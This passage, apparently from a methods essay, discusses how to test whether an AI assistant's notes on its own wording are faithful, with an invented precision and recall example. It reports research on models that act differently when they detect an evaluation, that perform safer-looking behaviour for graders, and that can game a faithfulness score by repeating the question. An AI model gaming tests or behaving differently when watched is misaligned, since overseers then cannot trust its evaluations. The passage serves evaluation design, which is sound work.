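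An assistant could do well on both of these tests and still give users too many notes. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) examine an older faithfulness test with the same flaw. That test resembles the inserted-word test behind Cheah and colleagues' reward, but counts only the cases in which the word changed the model's answer. A model can therefore get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues prove that a measure based on correlation can't be gamed this way, because mentioning words that made no difference lowers the model's score. The test set should therefore include the film summary with "slow" as well as the letter with "failed".

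A developer can take several kinds of matched prompts for the political test from existing work. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks for the case for and against each. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the vocabulary of their questions, built political assumptions into them, and added demographic details about the user. The assumptions shifted the answers more than loaded terms did. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutrality depends on the language of the prompt, so a developer should repeat the test in each language the assistant supports.

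Suppose the assistant repeats whatever label for immigrants the user typed. If it adds a note about the wording to 40% of answers with "illegal" and 10% of answers with "undocumented", its notes are slanted as a group. Equal rates don't prove that the notes are fair, because their content can still favor one side.

The hardest thing to test well is whether a model is writing its notes for graders. Many models can tell when they are being evaluated, and *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated shifted all three behaviours it measured toward what looks safer. For disclosure, that presumably means writing more notes. A developer could add "This is an evaluation of transparency" to half of the requests and compare how often the model writes notes with and without it.

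But equal rates could also mean that the assistant assumed every request was a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation even when their instructions described a real deployment. The probability was higher for text in the style of AI researchers. Even calling a harmful request hypothetical made some models up to 30 percentage points more likely to comply, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), so a test prompt should not begin with "Imagine a manager who".

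Checking whether the assistant mentions a test in its reasoning isn't enough to tell whether a disclosure is honest or performed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models studied. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. The best comparison uses requests that aren't tests. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's coding work with Claude. With users' permission, a developer could do the same with real letters and summaries, and check whether the assistant adds notes about its wording as often there as in the test set.

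The test with readers should measure their decisions, not their opinions of the note. Suppose that, without a note, 70% of people accept an operation after reading "90% survive" and 55% accept it after reading "10% die". If a note giving the other figure changes these to 64% and 61%, the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 3, and the assistant's choice of words matters much less. This measure works even though nobody can say which decision is right. A third group could read a note about a trivial word. If that note raises trust in the answer as much as the useful one does, readers are responding to the appearance of candour.

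A note that changes no decisions can still be honest. If the note is true and people are entitled to know that a label is disputed, it can be worth including anyway. Failing this test is a reason to rewrite the note or question its length, but giving a false reason for a word choice is a defect however readers respond.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer collects 200 answers, and a panel decides that 60 of them contain consequential wording. The assistant added a note to 80 answers, and 45 of those notes concern wording that the panel had picked out. Precision is the share of notes that are right, and recall is the share of consequential wordings that got a note:

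precision = 45 / 80 = 56%

recall = 45 / 60 = 75%

| | Notes | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant | 80 | 45 | 56% | 75% |
| A note on every answer | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at recall would prefer the assistant that flags everything. Siegel and colleagues recommend a correlation that avoids this problem. It is 0.47 for the assistant tested here and would be about 0 for one that added notes at random.

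Precision also depends on how common consequential wording is. The assistant flagged 35 (25%) of the 140 answers that didn't need a note. If it does the same in everyday use, where perhaps one answer in 20 needs a note, precision falls to 14%, and about six notes in seven are unnecessary. A developer who tests only on a balanced set could release an assistant whose notes users quickly learn to ignore.

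Suppose each of the 45 correct notes also contains a process claim, such as "I might have written 'did not meet'". The developer samples 20 drafts of each answer and finds the named alternative in at least one draft for 27 of the 45 notes, or 60%. So only 27 of all 80 notes, about a third, both concern a word that matters and give a supported account of the assistant's alternatives. If the assistant dropped the process claims and kept the usage notes, its precision and recall would stay the same, and it would no longer make unsupported process claims.

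With 45 claims, the margin of error on the 60% is about 14 points either way, so a rival assistant with 70% might not be any better.

### Who decides which words matter

The precision and recall in this example depend on how strict the panel is, even though the assistant's notes stay the same. A stricter panel might pick out only 40 of the 200 answers, 35 of which have notes. Precision would then be 44% and recall 88%. A more lenient panel might pick out 90, 60 of which have notes. Precision would then be 75% and recall 67%.

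Research on faithfulness has already produced disagreement this large. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint, in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of models to review the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, counted 69.7%. One Qwen model ranked first of twelve by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet's judgement.

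The methods differed most when the hint was a user's opinion. The combined method counted 97% of these cases as faithful, and Sonnet counted 54%. Young attributes this gap to different standards, since a keyword search only checks for a mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the model treated it as a reason. A grader of wording notes has to choose between the same two standards. The note "other phrases are possible" mentions alternatives, but the manager wouldn't learn from it that "failed" blames the employee.

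In principle, an experiment could replace the panel, because consequential wording is defined by its effect on readers. But detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision takes about 1,600 readers per version, or more than 600,000 readings for 200 answers with two versions each. A developer could instead run the experiment on a few answers and see which panel members best predicted the results. The panel should also include people from different political sides and not know which side the user leaned toward, a precaution Pradhan and colleagues took with their classifiers. Young recommends reporting the range across methods, and reporting precision as "44% to 75%, depending on the panel" would be more honest than giving a single figure.

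### Whether a rare alternative was "considered"

Resampling can miss real alternatives when the developer samples too few drafts, and it can turn up very unlikely ones when the developer samples many. A phrase with a probability of 5% is missing from 36% of batches of 20 drafts, so some of the 18 unsupported claims in the example may be true. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 drafts, but telling the manager that the assistant "might have written" it would be misleading. The developer should therefore set a minimum frequency in advance, such as 5%, and sample enough drafts to estimate how often a phrase appears.

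To say "I considered", an assistant needs a comparison in its written reasoning. A model may weigh two phrases without writing anything down, so a missing comparison doesn't show that the claim is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar point about hints: reasoning can be faithful without mentioning everything that influenced the answer. It also warns that mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it. Still, without a written comparison the claim has no support, and the assistant has little reason to make a claim that nobody can check when it can truthfully say "another phrase would be".

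### Whether faithfulness tests suit self-explanations

A broader objection comes from Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), who argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models give of themselves. Most of these tests change the input and watch what happens to the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues see three problems with this:

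- A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change in the output may have nothing to do with the edit.
- Tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can alter an answer even though no reader would consider the comma a reason.
- Removing part of the input doesn't reliably remove its influence. Models have gone on labelling a text as positive or negative after researchers deleted every word that expressed a feeling.

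The first two problems are serious for any test that runs each prompt once. Sampling many drafts deals with the randomness, and writing each edit in several ways shows how much of the change is due to phrasing alone.

The third problem is harder to solve, because causes can overlap. Suppose that a stern tone is enough to produce "failed", and so is the fact that the letter is a dismissal. If the developer softens the tone, "failed" stays, and the developer wrongly rules out tone as a reason. The code example shows the reverse. Gemma's mistake became much rarer when the investigator renamed either "max" or "min", so either name alone could be mistaken for the cause, though the mistake was common only when both were present. The developer can catch such cases by changing the suspected causes separately and together, but the number of combinations doubles with each added cause, so a letter with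 six plausible influences has 64.

Passing these tests supports the stated reason more strongly than failing them counts against it. If "failed" nearly disappears in gentle versions of the request but remains in reworded stern ones, tone clearly made a difference. If "failed" remains in the gentle versions too, the stated reason may be false, or something else may have been enough to produce the word without the stern tone.

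Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning it helps people make better decisions. They concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This holds when an assistant gives its reasons for choosing a word. A manager who reads "I chose 'failed' because you sounded stern" may write the next request more gently, but if tone had nothing to do with the choice, the next letter will contain "failed" again. A note that "did not meet" is milder doesn't carry this risk, because it makes no claim about why the assistant chose the word.
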